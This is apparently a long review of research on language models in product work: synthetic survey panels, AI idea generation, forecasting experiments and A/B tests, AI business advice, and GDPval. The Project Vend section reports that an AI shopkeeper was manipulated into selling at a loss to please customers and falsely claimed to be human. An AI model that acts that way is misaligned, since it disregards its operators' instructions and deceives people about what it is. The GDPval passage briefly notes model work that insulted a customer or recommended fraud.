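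Synthetic respondents can also help draft a survey. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists advice from tourism research to use them to test questions and materials, but not for the main study. Suchecki and Florès say their results also support using them to compare broad groups of the population, but not as digital twins or to study differences within a group. The budgeting company could use a synthetic panel to find confusing questions or roughly rank twenty descriptions of shared accounts. It should still survey real couples to learn how many would pay, how much, and which of them want privacy.

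Before relying on even a rough ranking from the model, the company could include a few features whose popularity it already knows and check whether the model ranks them correctly. But this would test the model on familiar features, and the best idea on the list may be unfamiliar. If a model's ratings depend mainly on what people have written about similar products, the good ideas that it rates poorly will tend to be the most original.

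## Generating ideas for new products

A product idea pairs a need with a way of meeting it. If interviews show that some couples want to keep gifts secret, the budgeting company needs ideas for how its app could help. Language models are good at this step. Professionals who used one in a large experiment at Procter & Gamble wrote better proposals, and young consumers preferred GPT-4's ideas to those of business students. AI ideas tend to resemble one another, though there are simple ways to make them more varied. Nobody yet knows whether highly rated AI ideas make better products.

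### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studied 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, at one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side, like the company's own early-stage teams. Those assigned AI used a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July) after an hour of training.

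Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as the need for a new product or better packaging. They wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, knowing that the best proposals would go to the heads of their units. Experts in business and technology scored the proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who had used AI. On average, a proposal received more than three scores.

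| Who wrote the proposal | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Average length | Share that reached the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person without AI | – | 381 words | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% |

The quality figures are in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal above about 64 per cent of the proposals that people wrote alone and without AI.

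One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. AI's benefit to pairs is less certain. Pairs with AI scored only about 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Pairs with AI reached the top 10 per cent almost three times as often as individuals without AI, but their lead over pairs without it on this measure could also be due to chance.

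The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it, and in many of them the AI had written over three-quarters of the sentences, so the judges may have been rewarding polish. Polish is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and score among people without AI, and the five initial ideas were also better with AI. It could still have had some effect in the much longer proposals that AI made common.

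AI also seems to have saved time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an early version of the results, in which pairs with AI took 12.7 per cent less time than one person without AI. In the same early version, individuals with AI took 16.4 per cent less time than one person without it. The 2026 article reports no result for time.

With AI, the difference between research and commercial staff's proposals almost disappeared. Judges rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals covered much the same range. Pairs without AI often produced proposals at one end of the scale or the other, probably because one member's view prevailed. Pairs with AI did so less often.

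Employees who seldom worked on new products benefited too. Working alone with AI, they scored about as well as pairs without AI that included someone who did such work regularly. An AI tool can tell a marketer what engineers generally worry about, but it can't warn her that the budgeting app's database allows only one owner per account unless somebody has given it that information. This may partly explain why the judges saw no significant difference in how feasible the proposals were.

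Procter & Gamble employs four of the article's authors and has funded the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work. Random assignment and blind judging make it unlikely that either connection produced the main result.

### Business students against GPT-4

AI had won more clearly in an earlier contest. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's product ideas with 200 that MBA students had submitted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' assignment was to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same instructions and collected 100 ideas, then 100 more after showing it six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton that he had "naively believed" creative work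 was where people would keep their lead the longest.

About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea on a five-point scale, as in a concept test. The researchers converted the ratings to purchase probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent and averaged them. If 5 of 20 people say they probably would buy a product, 10 say they might or might not, and 5 say they probably wouldn't, the product scores 50 per cent, even though nobody says they definitely would buy it.

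The students' ideas averaged 40.4 per cent. GPT-4's averaged 46.8 per cent without examples and 49.3 per cent with them. GPT-4 produced half of the 400 ideas but 35 of the 40 highest-rated.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested two less flattering explanations of this result. GPT-4 might simply have written better pitches, so they had it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and showed them to new raters. The average score rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. GPT-4 might also have been repeating products that already existed. Raters did find its ideas less novel, but only slightly, with averages of 36 to 37 per cent against 41 per cent for the students'. (Raters can compare an idea only with products they know, so they may have missed some copies.)

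The contest is a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would do against an experienced design team, because the students weren't professional inventors and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Why the best idea matters more than the average

A company can discard bad ideas at little cost, and it will build only a few of the others. One excellent idea among ninety-nine hopeless ones is worth more to it than a hundred decent ones, provided that somebody can pick it out. (People with AI at Procter & Gamble were worse at picking out their own best idea than pairs without it, though the ideas they picked were still better.)

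Terwiesch and colleagues explain that the best idea improves if a company has more ideas, if the average idea is better, or if quality varies more. AI clearly helps with the number. An idea from a company meeting costs tens or hundreds of dollars once staff time and overheads are included, while one more idea from a language model costs almost nothing. For scores that follow a bell curve, the three influences combine like this:

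expected best score = average score + k × standard deviation

The value of k depends on the number of independent ideas. It is about 1.5 for 10 ideas and 2.5 for 100.

An AI's ideas can score higher on average than people's while its best idea scores lower, if many of its ideas are repeats. Suppose a group of people produces 100 different ideas with an average score of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Their best idea should score about 65. If an AI produces 100 different ideas with an average of 46 and the same standard deviation, its best should score about 71. But if the AI's 100 ideas are really 10 ideas, each in ten versions that score the same, its best should score about 61, because it has had only ten tries.

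This did not happen in GPT-4's contest with the students. The ratings of its ideas varied about as much as the ratings of theirs, and most of the top-rated ideas came from GPT-4. The example matters more for a company that plans to generate thousands of ideas and assumes that each one is a new attempt.

### How alike the ideas are

Girotra and colleagues left open how much GPT-4's ideas resembled one another. Terwiesch and colleagues measured this with embeddings, the lists of numbers also used in semantic similarity rating. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4. Showing GPT-4 good examples improved its ideas' ratings but also raised their similarity slightly, to 0.43. When the researchers had a model rewrite all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 per cent of the gap in similarity remained, so writing style wasn't the main cause. They found the same pattern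 when they reanalysed three other teams' studies. Proposals written with AI at Procter & Gamble were also more alike than those written without it.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) argues that embeddings exaggerate the problem. In its data, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 because the wording differed.

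A language model sorted ideas for fitness products by area of fitness, psychological need and product form, which gives 810 possible combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 of these combinations, while GPT-4o covered 89 in 99 separate sessions of ten ideas each. The difference was large, though smaller than one would expect from embeddings.

Deng and colleagues separate two causes of low variety in ideas. The first is that sessions with a model start in much the same place. A birdwatcher and a software engineer will think of different fitness products because they know different things, whereas every session with a model draws on the same mixture of everyone's knowledge. The second is fixation, in which early ideas limit later ones. GPT-4o was no more prone to fixation than people were, since both explored new categories at almost exactly the same rate within a session.

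The first problem is worse in a newer model. Deng and colleagues took the first idea from each of ten sessions and counted how many of their 28 categories those ideas covered. Ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average and GPT-4o's covered 8.7, but those from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 reasoning model from OpenAI, covered only 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover 3. If the budgeting company and nine rivals each asked such a model for one idea, most might get nearly the same one without noticing.

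But some of the variety that models lack may not be very valuable. The student ideas least like any of GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase scores. Either they were worse ideas, or people found it harder to imagine wanting them after reading only a short description.

### Making the ideas more varied

Several cheap changes help. Terwiesch and colleagues tested them on the $50 product task, scoring variety as 1 minus the average similarity.

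| Source of the ideas | Variety |
| --- | --- |
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o as random people, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random limits, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting short ideas, then revising them to be more varied | 0.698 |
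| GPT-4o with ordinary instructions | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o producing one idea per session | 0.452 |

The bottom two rows show mistakes that are easy to make. In a new session for each idea, the model has no record of its earlier suggestions and starts in the same place each time, so it isn't like asking a new person. Asking for bolder ideas made many of them converge on a few features, especially scents. More eccentric personas and constraints didn't reliably help either. They moved the ideas further from the students' but produced new clusters.

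Combining models from several companies produced only slightly more varied ideas than GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model, which scored 0.756 for variety. But a company that combines models doesn't need to know beforehand which one to avoid. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 0.495, partly because it kept suggesting desk organisers. Temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, mattered less than the choice of model. Raising it from the lowest setting to the usual one increased GPT-4o's score only from 0.618 to 0.679.

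The instructions alone can make a large difference to how varied the ideas are. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) compared 35 prompts for GPT-4 and found similarity scores from 0.255 to 0.432, compared with 0.243 for groups of people. In Deng and colleagues' study, giving each session a randomly chosen ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who campaigned for library funding, raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 208, the same as the human total. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs reached only 164, perhaps because such people are too closely linked in the model's training data.

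Personas solve the first problem but worsen the second, because every idea in a session then comes from the same point of view. Deng and colleagues found that asking the model to list short titles, revise them to differ more from one another, and then write full descriptions reduced this fixation. When they combined this method with personas, the model's ideas were more varied than people's.

A company can also ask AI for more ideas. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance between a student's idea and the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. The student idea that was hardest to match remained far from any AI idea, at a distance of 0.711.

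These scores measure the variety of the ideas but not their quality. For the budgeting company, the most promising method in the table may be the one in which people supply the problems. The company already has a list of needs from its interviews, so it could ask several models for ten ways to keep a gift secret, then ten ways to reassure someone that the bills are paid. The needs are varied, so the ideas would be too, and each would at least address something a customer had mentioned.

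### From a good rating to a good product

Neither the Procter & Gamble experiment nor the contest with students followed its ideas to market, and no known study has built and sold both AI and human product ideas to compare the results. Terwiesch and colleagues defend their ratings by citing earlier research that found average purchase intent to be the best early indicator of an idea's later value, though it may still be a weak one. For example, an idea from one of their classes was a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down for walking. People surveyed about the shoe can say whether they like the idea, but they can't tell whether the heel wobbles until someone builds a prototype.

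The closest evidence comes from research ideas in computer science, and it is discouraging. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing the source of the ideas. Before the projects began, the AI ideas had scored higher overall, at 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0.

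That final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger drop in the AI ideas' scores probably isn't. Scores for expected effectiveness fell from 6.0 to 4.1 for the AI ideas and hardly changed for the human ones. Reviewers who could see the experiments noticed weaknesses that they had overlooked in the descriptions. Newer models may propose sounder research, and research ideas differ from consumer products. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with comparisons that judge ideas only by their descriptions, especially when one side is very good at writing them.

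Results from real customers are more encouraging in advertising. *AI and jobs* describes an experiment by Ju and Aral in which pairs of one person and one AI made 60 to 73 per cent more ads than pairs of people. In field tests, people clicked on both kinds about equally often. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that images from a carefully designed AI system attracted more clicks than human designers' images. Product ideas are harder to judge this way because they can still fail at engineering, manufacturing or pricing, whereas an ad is finished once someone has made it and gets clicks within days.

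A direct test would be expensive. According to Purdue University, one in four new products is no longer on sale after a year, and as many as 40 per cent are gone within two years. If AI ideas raised the two-year survival rate from 60 to 70 per cent, the improvement would be valuable, but researchers would need to follow about 350 launched products with AI ideas and 350 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Procter & Gamble could learn something sooner and more cheaply by recording how far each of the 550 workshop proposals gets in its development pipeline, since the best were good enough to enter it.

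## Choosing what to build, sell and charge

A company can build only a few of its ideas, and it has to decide whom each one is for and what to charge. People are worse at choosing than they expect. At large technology firms, most of the changes that teams thought worth testing don't help. By late 2026, language models could forecast the results of many published experiments with small errors, but there was little evidence that they could pick the winners of A/B tests. Choosing also involves deciding what each result is worth. An AI that ran a small shop was clearly told to make a profit, but customers talked it into selling goods at a loss.

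### How often a promising change helps

Technology firms keep records of their A/B tests, so they know how often their ideas work. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates published by several firms. A success is a change that the firm believes truly improved its main measure, such as revenue or repeat visits. Firms count successes differently, so the rates are approximate.

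| Where the tests ran | Changes that helped | Apparent wins that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Suppose a firm with a 10 per cent success rate tests 1,000 changes. Of the 100 that help, a test with the usual statistical power detects 80. Of the 900 that don't, about 22 will look like improvements by chance. So about 22 of the firm's 102 apparent wins are false, even though it ran every test properly.

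Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. These were mostly changes to products that Microsoft had already been improving for years. A young budgeting app probably has easier improvements left to make.

Professionals also struggle to guess which version of a page won an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a survey by Kohavi in which more than 200 practitioners guessed the results of eight real tests. Nobody won the prize for getting six right, and the average was 2.3. Dooskin showed 50 other tests to 15 people with at least two years' A/B testing experience. They picked the winner 48.5 per cent of the time, and did no better when they were confident. A majority vote among them got 24 of the 50 right. They agreed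 with one another far more often than chance would explain, so they seem to have shared mistaken ideas about what works.

An AI system could therefore match people at this kind of prediction without being very accurate, but it also needs to beat simple rules, such as always choosing the new version.

### Predicting results and judging their worth

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to generate new information, such as how many people will buy at a given price. Judgement means working out how much each possible result is worth. In the paper's example, a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent needs to know the probability of fraud, and also how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief.

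The two parts combine like this:

value of an option = sum of (probability of each result × worth of that result)

Suppose two managers have the same forecast for shared accounts, and it is reliable enough to treat as certain. 10,000 couples would buy them at $40 a year, and 6,000 would at $80. One manager works for a start-up that needs the money to survive. The other works for a credit union, a lender owned by its members, which offers the app to keep them out of debt. The credit union is willing to spend $30 a year to get one more couple budgeting together, so it adds $30 to the value of each sale.

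| | $40 a year | $80 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Couples who buy | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Value to the start-up | $400,000 | $480,000 |
| Value to the credit union | $700,000 | $660,000 |

The start-up should charge $80 and the credit union $40. A better forecast wouldn't lead them to the same price, because the credit union's choice depends on the $30 value it places on each extra couple, which isn't a fact about customers. If that value were less than $20, the credit union should charge $80 too.

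Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can supply judgement, because AI had no way to work out what people value. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2019. A current model could read the credit union's charter and past decisions and make a sensible guess at the $30. But it would be predicting the managers' judgement, which works only if they have already formed one. Managers often haven't decided how much they value a couple's budgeting until somebody makes them choose a price.

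In one model of decision-making, better prediction usually makes judgement more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult. For example, a manager gains little from working out how to respond to each of five situations if she can never tell which one she is in.

### Forecasting published experiments

Although GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the 70 American experiments, its forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. It was similarly accurate for experiments whose results weren't public when OpenAI trained it. The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's estimated effects were about twice the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's worked better than either alone. Most of these experiments measured what people said after reading a message.

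Experiments on real behaviour match a company's choices more closely. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of 276 field experiments from academic journals, on subjects such as clicking on ads and giving to charity. *The AI interviewer*, a later paper that reviews this work, puts the accuracy at about 78 per cent. Many of the experiments were old enough for a model to have read about the results, so the researchers examined those from 2024 separately.

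*The AI interviewer* also describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. It reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one thing changes the effect of another. Companies often need to know about interactions, such as whether a discount attracts new subscribers but makes no difference to old ones.

The best recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which covers experiments whose results first appeared in 2026. Researchers often publish a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave these plans to language models without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. One question was how a pricing change would affect the probability that a shop visitor bought something.

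The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. Vivalt also found that Astra's squared errors, which count large mistakes more heavily, were 39 per cent lower than those from predicting the average and 47 per cent lower than those from always predicting no effect. The other recent models did nearly as well, and all of them beat GPT-5.1, a model from 2025.

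Vivalt took unusual care to avoid testing the models on results they might have seen. She excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in a talk, an abstract or the news, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models still beat the simple average after she removed the papers they had forecast most accurately, the ones most likely to have leaked. She did not compare the models with human forecasters on the same questions. The experiments also had unusually detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer, so a product manager's two-line description of a feature would probably get a worse forecast.

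The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked the models for a range that had an 80 per cent chance of containing each result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75 to 83 per cent of the time. A company could use these ranges to decide what to test, since a wide range indicates that a result is hard to predict.

Using the ranges also requires judgement. A company that wants to pick the top tenth of its options could rank them by the average forecast or by the top of the range, which favours long shots. In Vivalt's data, switching from one rule to the other would replace 21 to 40 per cent of the picks. Some options have a high top of the range only because an experiment would measure them imprecisely. A company has good reason to favour long shots if it can drop its failures cheaply, but not if it is about to sign a ten-year contract.

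### Forecasting A/B tests

Results are much weaker for the small changes that companies test on their websites. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), who both work at Amazon, used 67 past comparisons of marketing designs from a large online shop. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers from the profiles of real ones, showed each of them both designs, and asked whether they would click.

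The simulation got the direction of the effect right in about 70 per cent of cases. Always predicting that the new design would do better was right 57 per cent of the time. Repeating a real test would reproduce its direction only about 69 per cent of the time, because the effects were small and the measurements noisy. The simulation also tended to predict improvements, and most of the real effects were positive. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 per cent isn't clear evidence that the simulation could distinguish good designs from bad ones.

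The simulation did worse on the company's actual decision, which was whether to launch the design, reject it as harmful or call the test inconclusive. It matched the real test's result 41 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. The effects it predicted were far too large. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by comparing the simulated customers' clicks with real customers' clicks before each test began. This cut the squared error about 77-fold on 16 experiments. But the correction mainly shrinks the predictions, so it may do little to help a company choose the better design.

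Dooskin tried a simpler method, giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of both versions of a web page and asking which one won. The new version had won about three-quarters of the tests, so a model could score well by always choosing it. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

kappa = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Across 330 tests, Gemini scored 0.14, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. On the roughly 150 tests with a statistically significant winner, it scored 0.11, which could be due to chance. The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better.

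Gemini looked more useful when Dooskin collected 16 to 20 votes from it on each test and counted only the tests with a clear majority, which were about half. On those with a significant winner, kappa rose to 0.31. A stricter rule, which counted only unanimous votes, then did no better than chance on tests that hadn't been used to choose it. Gemini's votes were unanimous on 33 of these tests and right on 25, or 76 per cent. But the new version had won 31 of the 33, so random guesses that chose the old version as often as Gemini did would have been right about 78 per cent of the time. That gives Gemini a kappa of −0.10, though 33 tests are too few to rule out some real skill.

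Gemini's mistakes resembled the experts'. In one case, all 36 of its votes went to an interactive introduction over the plain sign-up page that had won. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of this kind, so the company had a strong incentive to report better results.

*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), from Shopify, which provides software for online shops, reports a more encouraging result. The researchers built AI shoppers from the click records of each shop's real visitors and had them browse two designs of the shop in a live browser. In 77 per cent of cases, the design that led the AI shoppers to put products in a basket more often did the same for real shoppers. The researchers had chosen shops with plenty of traffic and obvious differences between the designs, which should make the direction easier to predict than in Amazon's tests. As with Hut and Masoero's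 70 per cent, the figure means less if most of the new designs moved sales in the same direction.

Models forecast economics experiments well and A/B tests badly, probably in large part because the effects in A/B tests are smaller. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors to the budgeting app's website subscribe. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no result is about 22 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 1.2 points, or nearly a quarter of all subscriptions. Kohavi and colleagues treat a change of a tenth as large for a single test, and at Bing even a month of successful tests usually raised revenue by only a few per cent. A model's errors are likely to be smaller where the effects are smaller, but they can still be too large to help a company choose between two buttons, even if a similarly accurate forecast would help a government choose between training programmes.

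An AI forecast may still be the best option for a small company, though. The budgeting company would need about 30,000 visitors in each group to reliably detect a rise in subscriptions from 5 to 5.5 per cent, according to Kohavi and colleagues' formula. If it gets 2,000 visitors a month, the test would take two and a half years. A forecast that is only slightly better than guessing might then be worth having, as long as nobody treats it as a test result.

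Data from real users can improve a simulation. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026), borrows a method from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure blood pressure instead of waiting years for strokes. A company could use simulated answers as a stand-in for people's, once it had learned from real users how the two are related. The simulated answers don't have to match people's, but they have to reflect whatever it is about a product change that affects people, and the relationship has to hold in the next test. The paper adds that long-term outcomes make this harder. For a subscription app, the outcome that matters most is often whether people are still paying a year later.

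Training a model on real behaviour isn't enough to ensure that it can predict how people will respond to a change. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used two field experiments, in Ghana and Sweden, that raised COVID-19 vaccination rates. After training on pilot data, models reproduced the vaccination rate in each group and, where the survey recorded people's attitudes, identified who was likely to get vaccinated. The researchers warn that reproducing these patterns isn't the same as predicting how people respond to an intervention. In the budgeting app, a model might learn which subscribers tend to cancel but not whether a lower price would keep them.

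### Ranking business models

A company can't test some choices on a random half of its customers, such as whether to sell itself to a bank or stay independent. For these choices, it has to rely on opinions of each option, which language models can provide cheaply.

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI rankings of business models with those of human experts. The study used one set of 60 AI-written business models and another of 60 from a competition, and varied the language model, its assigned role and the prompt. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'.

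Averaging helps because some of the errors are random. A model may prefer a plan in one run and reject it in the next, and these errors partly cancel out. Errors that every run shares don't. The benefit depends on how strongly the opinions are correlated:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

In Dooskin's tests of web pages, two votes by the same model on the same test had a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.51. A panel of 16 votes therefore gave only about as much information as two independent votes, and so did the 15 human experts. Mixing two Gemini models in one panel hardly helped, because they shared most of their preferences. A company that asks a model the same question a hundred times will get a steadier answer, but after the first few responses it will learn very little more about whether that answer is right.

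Resembling experts is also a modest achievement if the experts are poor judges. Experts in A/B testing agree with one another about web pages and are still wrong half the time. Experts may be better at judging whole businesses, where an experienced investor can spot a plan with no way of reaching its customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and found that language models generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. A small company that can't afford a panel of experts could benefit from a cheap language model that imitates one, but the model would share the panel's blind spots, which matter most for unusual ideas.

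### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

A good recommendation helps only if someone acts on it sensibly. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, a business assistant built on GPT-4. They then tracked revenue and profit, which matter more directly to a company than the outcomes most studies of AI advice measure.

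The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. Both figures come from splitting the sample, so they are less certain than the finding that the two groups responded differently.

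The groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed. Suppose the assistant tells two café owners to cut prices, advertise and open earlier. The first has empty tables all morning, and lower prices might fill them. The second owner's café is already full, so she would serve the same number of people for less money. Each owner has to recognise which suggestion fits her café, and an owner who is good at that was probably doing better to begin with.

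This looks more like a failure of prediction than of values. Both groups presumably wanted higher profits, but the weaker one misjudged what would produce them. The assistant could have predicted better if it had known about the empty tables. A newer model might ask about them before giving advice. Asking would help most with facts the owner knows but hasn't thought to mention, and less if she doesn't know why her customers come.

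The result also qualifies the usual argument for having a person make the final choice. At Procter & Gamble, people using AI were worse than pairs without it at picking their own best idea. A weak manager who chooses from a longer list of plausible suggestions may end up with a worse idea than she would have thought of alone.

### The shop that Claude ran

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office without a human manager. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, was in charge for about a month in the first phase. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, helped set up the experiment.

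Willison reports that in *Project Vend*, Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office chat system and change prices. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. They also said that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and gave rough limits on how much to order. So people had already made the main judgement, that profit was what mattered, and Claudius had to predict what would sell and act on those predictions.

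Claudius quickly found suppliers when employees asked for unusual products, including some Dutch ones. But it lost money over time. Employees enjoyed provoking it, and talked it into selling them cubes of tungsten, an expensive metal, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded in June 2025 that it "would not hire Claudius", though it thought most of the failures had clear remedies.

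Stocking the cubes was arguably a mistake of prediction, since a joke among a few employees is poor evidence of what the rest of the office will buy. Selling them below cost is harder to explain that way, because nobody needs a forecast to know that it loses money. Claudius may have lost track of what it had paid, but it more likely gave too much weight to pleasing the customer. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, it had the right values in its instructions but acted on different ones. The blue blazer episode was neither kind of mistake and is hard to classify.

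The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models, better tools and more bureaucracy made the shop profitable. Because all three changed, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

Customers could still manipulate the AI running the shop, and it still made legal errors and some erratic decisions. The legal errors mostly came from gaps in knowledge, which newer models may well have closed. Manipulation is a different problem, because a model can predict a customer's behaviour accurately and still give in to them. The Decoder concludes that without strict guidelines, AI agents are often too friendly and lack business sense. The models in the second phase are now about a year old, and later ones may be harder to manipulate.

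An office shop is a harsher test than a normal business in one way, because it is full of people trying to trick the shopkeeper, but it is much easier in others. The shop makes many small decisions, its owner can soon see which ones lost money, and a mistake might lose only a few metal cubes. The owner can also turn many judgements into rules, such as never selling below cost without approval. The budgeting company could apply the same rule to discounts. It couldn't write a rule for choosing between shared accounts and a way to split bills with flatmates, because it will make that choice only once and hasn't yet decided whether attracting more couples matters more than making more money.

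## Delivering one document and delivering a project of several weeks

Once the budgeting company has decided to build shared accounts, somebody has to write the specification, revenue forecast and launch plan, then keep them up to date for weeks while engineers, lawyers and salespeople raise objections. AI agents are good at writing a single document from clear instructions. In February 2026, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in about three-quarters of comparisons. Agents are less reliable over a whole project, where they often record a change in one file but leave the old version in another.

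### One document from clear instructions

The best evidence on single documents comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compare unlabelled work by models and professionals. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices, following World Health Organization standards. A retail executive among the experts said the tasks resembled their regular work, including revenue forecasts and competitive analysis.

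Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in September 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 per cent on the 220 public tasks. It stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating. Claude therefore probably won some of its comparisons because of how its work looked.

A document that loses the comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in 23 per cent of cases the experts preferred GPT-5's version. But 29 per cent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, about 3 per cent, were for errors as serious as insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

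Some weaknesses were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and check them before submitting. It did so in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15 per cent, and the share of slide decks with severe formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that the best win-or-tie rate had risen to 74 per cent by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro reached that rate by winning 60 per cent of its comparisons and tying 14 per cent. The ordinary GPT-5.2 had a similar rate of 71 per cent, but with fewer wins (50 per cent) and more ties (21 per cent).

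These results depend on how much context the instructions give. GDPval's prompts give the model the full context, and graders called 89 per cent of them well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Before the budgeting company could expect a good specification, it would have to supply that context itself, which would require knowing what the engineers and lawyers think.

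Brand and Burnham also found that about 5 per cent of GDPval's tasks require a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed. A model with web access can look up what happened, which the professional couldn't do. These tasks are too few to explain much of the rise, but their share will grow as the benchmark ages.

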